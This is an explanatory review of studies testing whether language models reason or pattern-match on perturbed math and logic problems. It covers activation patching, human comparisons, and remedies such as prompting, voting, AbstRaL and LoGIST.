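Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that final answers are not enough to diagnose a model. They distinguish memorisation, which survives only small changes in wording, from comprehension, which consists of learned associations that also survive paraphrase. They reserve "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. By these definitions, a model could pass a paraphrase test through comprehension alone. They want evaluators to check whether a model's intermediate steps are valid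 and whether those steps produced the answer.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, graded the steps on a large scale. The test has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage, typically of 37 words. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times. Here are the results when the prompt asked for an explanation:

| Share of responses | Without the passage | With the passage |
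|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The passage lowered the share of correct reasoning almost as much as the share of correct answers, while the answers still followed from the steps about as often as before. This suggests that the errors mostly arose in the reasoning steps, not in a slip at the end of a sound solution. Across all the prompts, the loss was 12.3 points, and models that reason by default lost about as much as those with no reasoning mode.

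That contrasts with the re-test of GSM-NoOp, where the testers detected no drop after removing ambiguous clauses. The economics problems are much harder, which may explain the difference, although the loss was largest on problems that the models rated as easy. Akimitsu didn't test neutral passages of the same length for comparison. It also keeps the problems private to prevent contamination, so readers can't judge whether the passages are ambiguous.

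Different models can fail the same test for different reasons. On GSM-Symbolic, Phi-2 seemed to struggle with arithmetic and Gemma 2B with keeping track of the numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* attributes the drops of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral to patterns learned in training, but only by ruling out other explanations. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop disappeared when the researchers rewrote the worked examples and left the test questions unchanged. A model that had memorised those questions should have kept much of its advantage.

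### Inside a model that subtracts the wrong number

Written steps don't always match what happens inside the model, so some researchers examine its internal processing directly. Qu and Gomes did this with Llama 3.3 70B and their recreated version of GSM-NoOp. The model processes text in 80 layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes them on to the next. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another:

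1. Run the model on a problem with a harmless filler sentence, which it solves, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the same problem with a no-op clause, which it gets wrong.
3. At one layer of the second run, overwrite the activations for the problem's text with the saved ones, and let the model continue.
4. Repeat this at each layer and see where the patch still restores the right answer.

The patch fully restored the probability of the right answer up to layer 22, but its effect had fallen to about 10% by layer 36. Between those layers, the model must have copied whatever caused the error out of the problem text's activations, so replacing them later made little difference.

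Qu and Gomes had already patched between problems that require different operations, and the effect had faded over the same layers. When two problems differed only in their numbers, the effect did not fall sharply until layer 40. They conclude that the distractor corrupts the choice of operations, not the choice of numbers.

They also looked at attention heads, the components in each layer that move information between tokens. Between layers 23 and 36, they found 134 heads that attended to the no-op clause and made the model less likely to use the number in it, and 163 that made the model more likely to use it. Doubling the output of the 134 heads corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% for about as many random heads from other layers.

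On ordinary problems that the model could solve, switching off all 297 heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 2%, while switching off random heads left it at 98%. In one problem, fog spreads over a city 42 miles wide, advancing 3 miles in each 398 minutes, so covering all of it takes 14 × 398 = 5,572 minutes. With random heads off, the model set up the calculation correctly but answered 5,570. With the 297 heads off, it answered 398. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, classified 91% of the sampled failures with the 297 heads off as wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% of those with random heads off.

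This is good evidence that these heads help the model choose operations, but their role in distraction is less clear. Doubling the 163 heads that pushed *towards* the irrelevant number also corrected 33% of the wrong answers. The random heads came from other layers, so the comparison doesn't show that these heads matter more than others in the same layers. Qu and Gomes also chose the heads using many of the wrong answers they then tried to correct.

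Patching can show that the model planned the wrong operations, but not whether it read the clause carelessly or had a good reason to read it that way. A reader who decides that broken pencils don't count would also add a subtraction to the plan.

### Failures after changing names and number formats

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied activation patching to much simpler variants. They changed either the characters' names or the number format (for example, "$5" to "5 dollars") in 677 GSM8K problems. They define a flip as a case where the model answers the original problem correctly and the variant incorrectly.

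| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips with new number formats | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Flips overall | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Failures corrected by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Failures corrected by the best repair | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

The flip rates are suspiciously high. By that definition, Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the source problems used for the number-format test and at most 36.9% of their variants. In the GSM-Symbolic re-test, an earlier version of the same model solved only 36% of the GSM8K originals. Mistral would therefore have to do surprisingly well on the sources, then fail most of the problems it had solved after a change such as writing "5 dollars". Perhaps a script misread some replies, or the count included changes from one wrong answer to another.

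Han and colleagues conclude that failures are concentrated in a few layers in Llama 3 but spread through the network in Qwen and Mistral. They tried two main repairs. One adds the average difference between source and variant activations to each run, and the other retrains a few layers. As they had predicted, Llama's failures were the easiest to repair. But the study has only one main example of each pattern, so any other difference between the models could explain this result. The gap between Qwen and Mistral could easily be due to chance. Han and colleagues also didn't compare their repairs with a random baseline. In Qu and Gomes's experiment, doubling random heads corrected 19% of failures, more than any of these repairs, though in a different model and on a different kind of failure.

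These findings may not apply to stronger models. Both studies needed models whose internals can be inspected, and used ones from 2023 and 2024. Han and colleagues got patching rates of 0%, 5% and 72% on three models of similar size, so results from one model are a poor guide to another, even at similar size. When Qu and Gomes repeated their work on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B, the stages appeared in the same order, but doubling the heads helped less. A newer model that writes a long chain of thought can also detect and replace a bad plan, which an experiment on a single early commitment may not capture.

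### How people do on the same kind of test

If people who can solve a problem also fail its variants, a model's failure is weaker evidence that it isn't reasoning. Research is mixed on whether irrelevant information makes school problems harder. According to the review *Word problems*, extra information lowers pupils' accuracy because they believe they should use every number. But *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* found no significant difference between problems with and without irrelevant numbers for pupils in grades 3 to 6.

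Presentation seems to matter for people too. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a review of research on probability problems, describes an experiment in which irrelevant numbers did not hurt performance when the problem stated frequencies clearly, but unnecessary description did, especially among people less comfortable with numbers.

These studies didn't use the problems that researchers give to models, so they don't show how many people would subtract the five small kiwis. In two recent studies, however, people and models answered the same questions.

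Unlike the models, the 100 people in the riddle study did better on the edited riddles, solving 80.5% of them compared with 50.5% of the originals. A person who hasn't heard a riddle before has no remembered trick to apply, so this result supports the view that memory caused many of the models' errors.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found more similarity between people and models. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one, Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali, and replacing Chicago with a painting doesn't change the answer. But people were right 64% of the time with distant places and 58% with nearby objects, a small difference that is in effect a failure on a renaming test.

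In another scenario, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The right completion is that the soup gets colder, but both people and models often got this wrong. Inattention alone doesn't explain the errors, because when a second group of 70 people were shown the questions they had missed a second time, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some even defended them. A reader may assume that the stove is mentioned for a reason, and the same assumption makes some no-op clauses misleading.

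Studdiford and Lupyan also altered individual components inside models. Components that responded to a scenario's specific content did more to make the models' answers resemble people's than components that responded to its structure. They conclude that people, like models, rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, but for people this is only an analogy, since nobody can run the same experiment on a human brain. The resemblance was also weaker for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which scored 87% and 90% against people's average of 71% and made errors less like people's.

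### From "fails some variants" to "does not reason"

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, because a solver could reach a familiar one by repeating steps it has seen before. They infer from the drops in accuracy on GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp that models mostly match patterns from their training data. They accept that this goes beyond memorising words, since the patterns can include fairly abstract steps, but they don't consider it formal reasoning.

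Critics have two main replies. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), the March re-test of GSM-NoOp, argues that the models acted sensibly, because people don't usually mention that some of the fruit is small unless it matters. Qu and Gomes accept that the answers are wrong but attribute them to a fault in one stage of an otherwise orderly process.

The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because choosing the operations is most of the reasoning in a school word problem. A fault there is not minor, even if it affects only a few layers. But Llama 3.3 70B solves 95% of the problems when the clause is left out, so it can usually choose the right operations.

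A model that fails some variants may still be able to reason. Concluding that it can't assumes that anything that reasons will solve every equivalent variant of a problem it can solve, and people don't meet that standard. It is more defensible to assume that a solver that reasons will fail less often than one that matches surface patterns. How strongly a failure then counts as evidence against reasoning depends on the variant.

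Suppose a reasoning solver fails 5% of variants whose added clause is clear, and a pattern-matching solver fails 40%. A failure on one of these variants is eight times as likely from the pattern matcher. If the clause is ambiguous and the rates are 35% and 40%, a failure is only 1.14 times as likely from the pattern matcher, so it provides almost no evidence about which kind of solver failed. Testing a larger number of ambiguous clauses doesn't help much, because nobody knows the two rates precisely enough to rely on such a small difference. This is why the dispute over whether GSM-NoOp's clauses were fair matters so much.

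Success is limited evidence in the same way. With the first pair of rates, the reasoning solver is about 1.6 times as likely as the pattern matcher to pass a clear variant. But if the pattern matcher has trained on many rewordings and also passes 95% of the time, success doesn't distinguish the two.

Harder and newer problems provide a different kind of evidence. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts a report from Apple researchers that reasoning models can suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" with the models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem. It had no published solution to recall, so the result meets the requirement of a new goal far better than any school problem. The result is strong evidence against the claim that language models in general can't reason,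 though it doesn't show how often an irrelevant fact would mislead the same model.

The claim that a model often subtracts a number when a clause attaches it to the objects being counted would be more useful to a tester than the claim that the model does not reason, which makes no clear prediction about which problems it will get wrong. The narrower claim predicts what will happen with the next such clause, and a few dozen new problems would be enough to check it.

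## Reducing the failures by prompting and training

Changing the prompt, using more computation for each answer, or training the model can reduce failures on variants. Better prompts take almost no extra effort or computation and usually help a little. Voting among several answers and reasoning for longer take more computation and tend to help more. Training has produced large gains in small models, but it can also teach a model to handle the kinds of change the test uses, which makes the test less informative.

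### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant facts

Shi and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of distractors by telling the model, "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." They also put a distractor in the worked example that came before each problem. In that example, Elsa and Anna have some apples, and the distractor is that Liz has 4 peaches. The solution never mentions Liz. The table shows code-davinci-002's results on GSM-IC.

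| Prompt | Correct answers | Problems solved under every distractor |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary worked example | 72.4% | 6 of 100 |
| With the instruction | 77.8% | 15 of 100 |
| With a distractor in the example | 76.8% | 14 of 100 |
| With both | 78.1% | 17 of 100 |

The model scored 95.0% without distractors, so the instruction recovered about a quarter of the loss.

An instruction like this could lead a model to ignore facts that matter. On ordinary GSM8K problems, it lowered the score from 60.3% to 58.8% with chain-of-thought prompting but raised it slightly with two other prompt styles, so it did no consistent harm. A stricter check would pair each distractor with a similar sentence that does change the answer. In problem (A), "5 of the pencils are slightly shorter than the rest" leaves the answer at 29, while "She then throws away 5 of the rest" makes it 24. A model that ignores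 both sentences would get only the first version right.

### Worked examples

Adding examples to the prompt can lower accuracy on problems that contain irrelevant facts. When Shi and colleagues used four ordinary examples instead of one, the GSM8K score rose from 60.3% to 66.3%, but accuracy on distractor problems with more than two steps, with the instruction included, fell from 76.0% to 70.6%. They suggest that the model overfitted to the examples.

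GSM-Symbolic, the paper that introduced GSM-NoOp, also tested prompts with solved examples. The model saw eight solved versions of the same question, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause, before the version with the clause. Most models did no better, though a few weaker ones improved a lot. The paper interprets this as a sign of a deep problem, since the examples had already shown every step of the solution. But the examples might also mislead, because after eight versions of the pencil problem without short pencils, a reader could reasonably suspect that the short pencils in the ninth affect the answer.

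The other experiment avoids this difficulty. The eight examples were different questions, each with an irrelevant clause and a solution that ignored it. Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. If these models had failed only because the clauses were ambiguous, eight demonstrations of the intended reading should have helped. This is some evidence that the mistakes were real, at least for these two small models from 2024.

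For deduction, Zhou and colleagues compared four prompts in LGMT. These are the averages for their six models:

| Prompt | Both versions right | Same wrong answer twice | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.4% | 23.1% | 21.5% |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 56.5% | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| Worked examples | 59.9% | 18.3% | 21.8% |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 64.7% | 14.2% | 21.2% |

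Worked examples with reasoning raised the share of pairs with two right answers by 9 points, and the share with the same wrong answer twice fell by nearly as much. The average flip rate hardly changed. Perhaps the examples taught the models the benchmark's conventions, such as when to answer Unknown, which would correct both versions of a problem. The flip rate changed more for some models, falling from 23.1% to 18.6% for GPT-5.2 and rising from 22.3% to 26.0% for DeepSeek Chat.

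Zhou and colleagues warn that step-by-step reasoning without examples can make models less stable. DeepSeek Reasoner's flip rate did rise, from 20.7% to 29.4%. But it also got both versions right in 56.7% of pairs, up from 49.9%, and its share of repeated wrong answers fell by half. A model that used to get both versions wrong and now gets one right has improved, even though it flips more.

### Stating the rules of equivalence

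Liu and colleagues put the laws of logic in the prompt, giving a formula for each law and a sentence on when to use it. On their mixed set of rewritten rules, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's score rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

They conclude that stating the rules isn't enough for a model to apply them. That may be right, but the hints also leave sentences like "It is not the case that Ivo is a guide, or he speaks Greek" ambiguous. A prompt with a few rewritten rules in English, each next to its plain version, would test their explanation better.

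### Voting over several answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a simple way to use more computation. The model solves the same problem several times, with some randomness, and the most common answer becomes the final one. This works when wrong solutions vary more in their answers than right ones do.

Voting helped far more on GSM-IC than any instruction. With 20 solutions per problem, Shi and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. A prompt that first split the problem into smaller questions reached 77.5% with one solution and 93.4% with voting. Even then, the model solved only 45 of the 100 problems under every distractor. (That is better than it sounds. With about 40 variants of each problem and independent errors, 93.4% accuracy would give only about 7.)

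Voting over several solutions to the same prompt can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. If the prompt's wording causes the mistake, voting over several wordings may help. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) has the model paraphrase the problem, solve each paraphrase, and take the most common answer overall. The total number of solutions is the same as in ordinary voting, so any gain has to come from the variety of wordings.

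Suppose a model answers (B) correctly 40% of the time in the source wording and 70% of the time in each of four paraphrases. The majority of 25 answers to the source wording will be right only about 15% of the time. With five answers to each of the five wordings, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If the model is instead right 70% of the time in the source wording and 40% in each paraphrase, perhaps because the paraphrases are unclear, spreading the 25 answers across the five wordings lowers the chance of a correct majority from 98% to about a third.

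The measured gains are modest. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) favours answers that stay the same when the wording varies, and reports scores 0.8 to 2.4 points above ordinary majority voting in five comparisons. In the paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1's most common answer across wordings was no more accurate than its answer to the original wording.

### Longer reasoning

Romanou and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought protects Claude 4.5 Opus from typos, missing words and extra spaces. (They didn't include paraphrases in this test.)

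| | Original prompts | Changed prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With a chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Damaged prompt text raised the error rate by about a third with or without a chain of thought, from 8.00% to 10.79% without one and from 6.98% to 9.36% with one. The increase in percentage points was smaller with a chain of thought, and the difference is statistically significant. However, the chain of thought made errors rarer in general and gave little specific protection against damaged text. A GPT-5 judge also rated the reasoning slightly worse when the prompt contained errors.

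Romanou and colleagues also state that worked examples make models more sensitive to changes in the prompt. Their averages don't really support this, since the overall drop was smaller with examples for four of the six open models.

Models trained to reason at length benefit much more on logical rewrites. In the tests described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini became much more consistent with reasoning turned on, and GPT-5.4 at its highest setting solved nearly all the ordering problems, restated or not, except in the longest lines. For current models, turning on reasoning is probably the most effective remedy that doesn't require further training, provided the model has enough tokens to finish.

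### AbstRaL: solving the problem in symbols first

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained small models to work out the general form of a problem before using its numbers. For problem (A), the steps are:

1. Replace the numbers with symbols: "Mara buys [in0] boxes of [in1] pencils and gives [in2] pencils to her brother."
2. Have the model list the smaller questions it needs to answer, then answer each one in symbols: out0 = in0 × in1, and out1 = out0 − in2.
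3. Extract these equations with a script.
4. Put the numbers back and let an equation solver calculate 3 × 12 − 7 = 29.

The model first learns to imitate solutions to GSM8K training problems that Llama 3.3 70B has rewritten in this format. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and receives a score, or reward, for each attempt. One part of the reward is for the right final answer. The other compares the model's equations $\tilde A$ with the correct ones $A$:

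$$r = r_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(\tilde A, A)}{\text{length of the longer one}}\right).$$

The edit distance is the number of symbols to add, remove or replace. The equations for (A) have 11 symbols, counting the separator. A model that also subtracts an irrelevant number adds two symbols, for a total of 13. It gets no reward for its final answer but still gets $1 - 2/13$, or 85%, of this part of the reward.

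Gao and colleagues tested the models on GSM-Plus, which has variants of every GSM8K test problem. For comparison, they applied reinforcement learning to the same models with ordinary solutions.

| Model and method | Original | Reworded | New numbers | Distractor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, worked examples only | 42.4% | 43.6% | 34.8% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, ordinary training | 38.0% | 40.8% | 30.9% | 15.2% |
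| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AbstRaL | 46.7% | 46.3% | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, worked examples only | 91.8% | 90.5% | 84.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, ordinary training | 93.4% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AbstRaL | 89.2% | 89.9% | 89.1% | 82.3% |

Changing the numbers no longer lowers either model's score, as expected when a solver does the arithmetic. The results with distractors are impressive for the smallest model but less so for the larger one. The larger model's score dropped by 6.9 points after AbstRaL training and 11.9 after ordinary training, but most of that difference came from AbstRaL's lower score on the original problems. On the distractor problems, AbstRaL scored only 0.8 points higher.

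The solution format seems to matter most when problems contain distractors. When Gao and colleagues removed the list of smaller questions and the restating of relevant facts at each step, the 7B model's score on problems with distractors fell from 82.3% to 66.8%, while its score on the original problems barely changed. This fits the GSM-IC results, where splitting the problem into smaller questions also helped.

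The 7B model still scored 81.8% when it did every step itself, including the first, in which Llama 3.3 70B otherwise replaces the numbers. This suggests that the smaller model's performance does not depend on the larger one filtering out the distractors.

### LoGIST: giving the model a diagram of the premises

Liu and colleagues developed LoGIST for deduction. It relies on decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes/no questions that show when a set of premises is true. For (B), the diagram is:

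1. Is Ivo a guide? If yes, the premises can't all be true. If no, continue.
2. Does Ivo speak Greek? If yes, the premises can't all be true. If no, they are all true.

If the order of the questions is fixed and a program merges duplicate parts, equivalent premises about the same facts always produce the same diagram. The source of (B) and the version about people who don't speak Greek therefore share a diagram.

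A small neural network, the encoder, turns the diagram into a list of numbers. It learns to produce similar lists for diagrams with the same structure and different lists for diagrams with different structures. The language model receives this list at several of its layers while it processes the problem.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 problems whose rules all had the "if … then" form, then tested it on rewritten rules that it had never seen in training. They used three training methods: imitation of worked solutions, and two kinds of reinforcement learning called PPO and GRPO. These are the results on the mixed rewrites:

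| Training method | Flips without LoGIST | Flips with LoGIST | Accuracy without LoGIST | Accuracy with LoGIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 19.0% | 15.8% | 63.5% | 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.9% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% | 16.6% | 62.7% | 66.8% |

When used with reinforcement learning (GRPO), LoGIST more than halved how often the model's answer flipped between equivalent versions of a problem, but accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points. Both versions come with the same diagram, which makes the model more likely to give the same answer to both, whether or not that answer is right. The training method mattered about as much as LoGIST, since imitation training without LoGIST led to nearly as few flips as GRPO with it.

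The rewritten rules were new to the language model but not really to the encoder, because they produce the same diagrams as the "if … then" rules. The program that builds the diagrams therefore does most of the matching between equivalent rules.

That program also comes close to solving the problem, because whenever the question is about a single fact, a few lines of code could read the label off the diagram. In the diagram for (B), for example, answering "yes" to the first question makes the premises impossible, so Ivo can't be a guide and the label is False. The language model apparently can't use the diagram this way. When Liu and colleagues wrote the diagram out in the prompt and trained the model by imitation, accuracy on the mixed rewrites rose only from 63.5% to 63.9%, and flips increased.

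In practice, building the diagram requires first translating the English into formulas. Liu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for this, and 73.6% of its translations of the mixed problems had the right structure. LoGIST scored 65.6% with these translations, compared with 62.7% for GRPO alone. A logic solver using the same translations should get at least 73.6% right, so LoGIST is more interesting as a training experiment than as a way to get correct answers.

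### Training on the tester's own changes

The most direct remedy is to train the model on variants, but a model can learn to recognize the kind of change instead of learning to reason. After training on thousands of problems with no-op clauses, it may learn to skip any sentence that compares the size of some objects with the rest. It would then pass every test where the comparison is irrelevant and fail when size matters, as in a problem where Mara gives away only the short pencils.

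The benefits of such training can be narrow. GSM-Symbolic reports an experiment in which Phi-3.5 was trained on 10,000 problems made by adding one relevant clause to the paper's templates. The model then did slightly better on new problems of that kind but worse on problems with two added clauses.

A smaller drop after training doesn't by itself show that a model has improved. The model that Jiang and Zhai fine-tuned had a smaller drop, but its answers also agreed with each other less often.

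Several precautions help:

- Hold out whole kinds of change, and not only individual problems. If the training included contraposition and double negation, test the model on De Morgan's laws or added premises.
- Write new templates after the training has finished, and keep them private.
- Include altered problems, such as the reversed rule in (B), to catch a model that has learned to repeat the source's answer.
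- Train a second copy of the model on the same number of ordinary problems, to separate the effect of the variants from the effect of extra practice.

AbstRaL meets the first and last of these conditions fairly well. Its training problems came from GSM8K without added distractors, so the improvement on distractors was on a kind of change that the training didn't include. Gao and colleagues also tested the 7B model on other benchmarks. Its score on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, rose from 43.7% to 54.8%, but its score on MATH rose only from 83.5% to 83.9%. The reported gain on AIME 2024, from 13.3% to 16.7%, is one more problem out of 30.

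Testers usually don't know which kinds of prompt change a commercial developer has used in training, but they can compare a model's scores on well-known changes with its score on a new one that people find equally easy. If the model loses 1 point on the well-known changes and 8 on the new one, the developer has probably trained it on the well-known ones, and its score on those is a poor guide to how it handles other changes.
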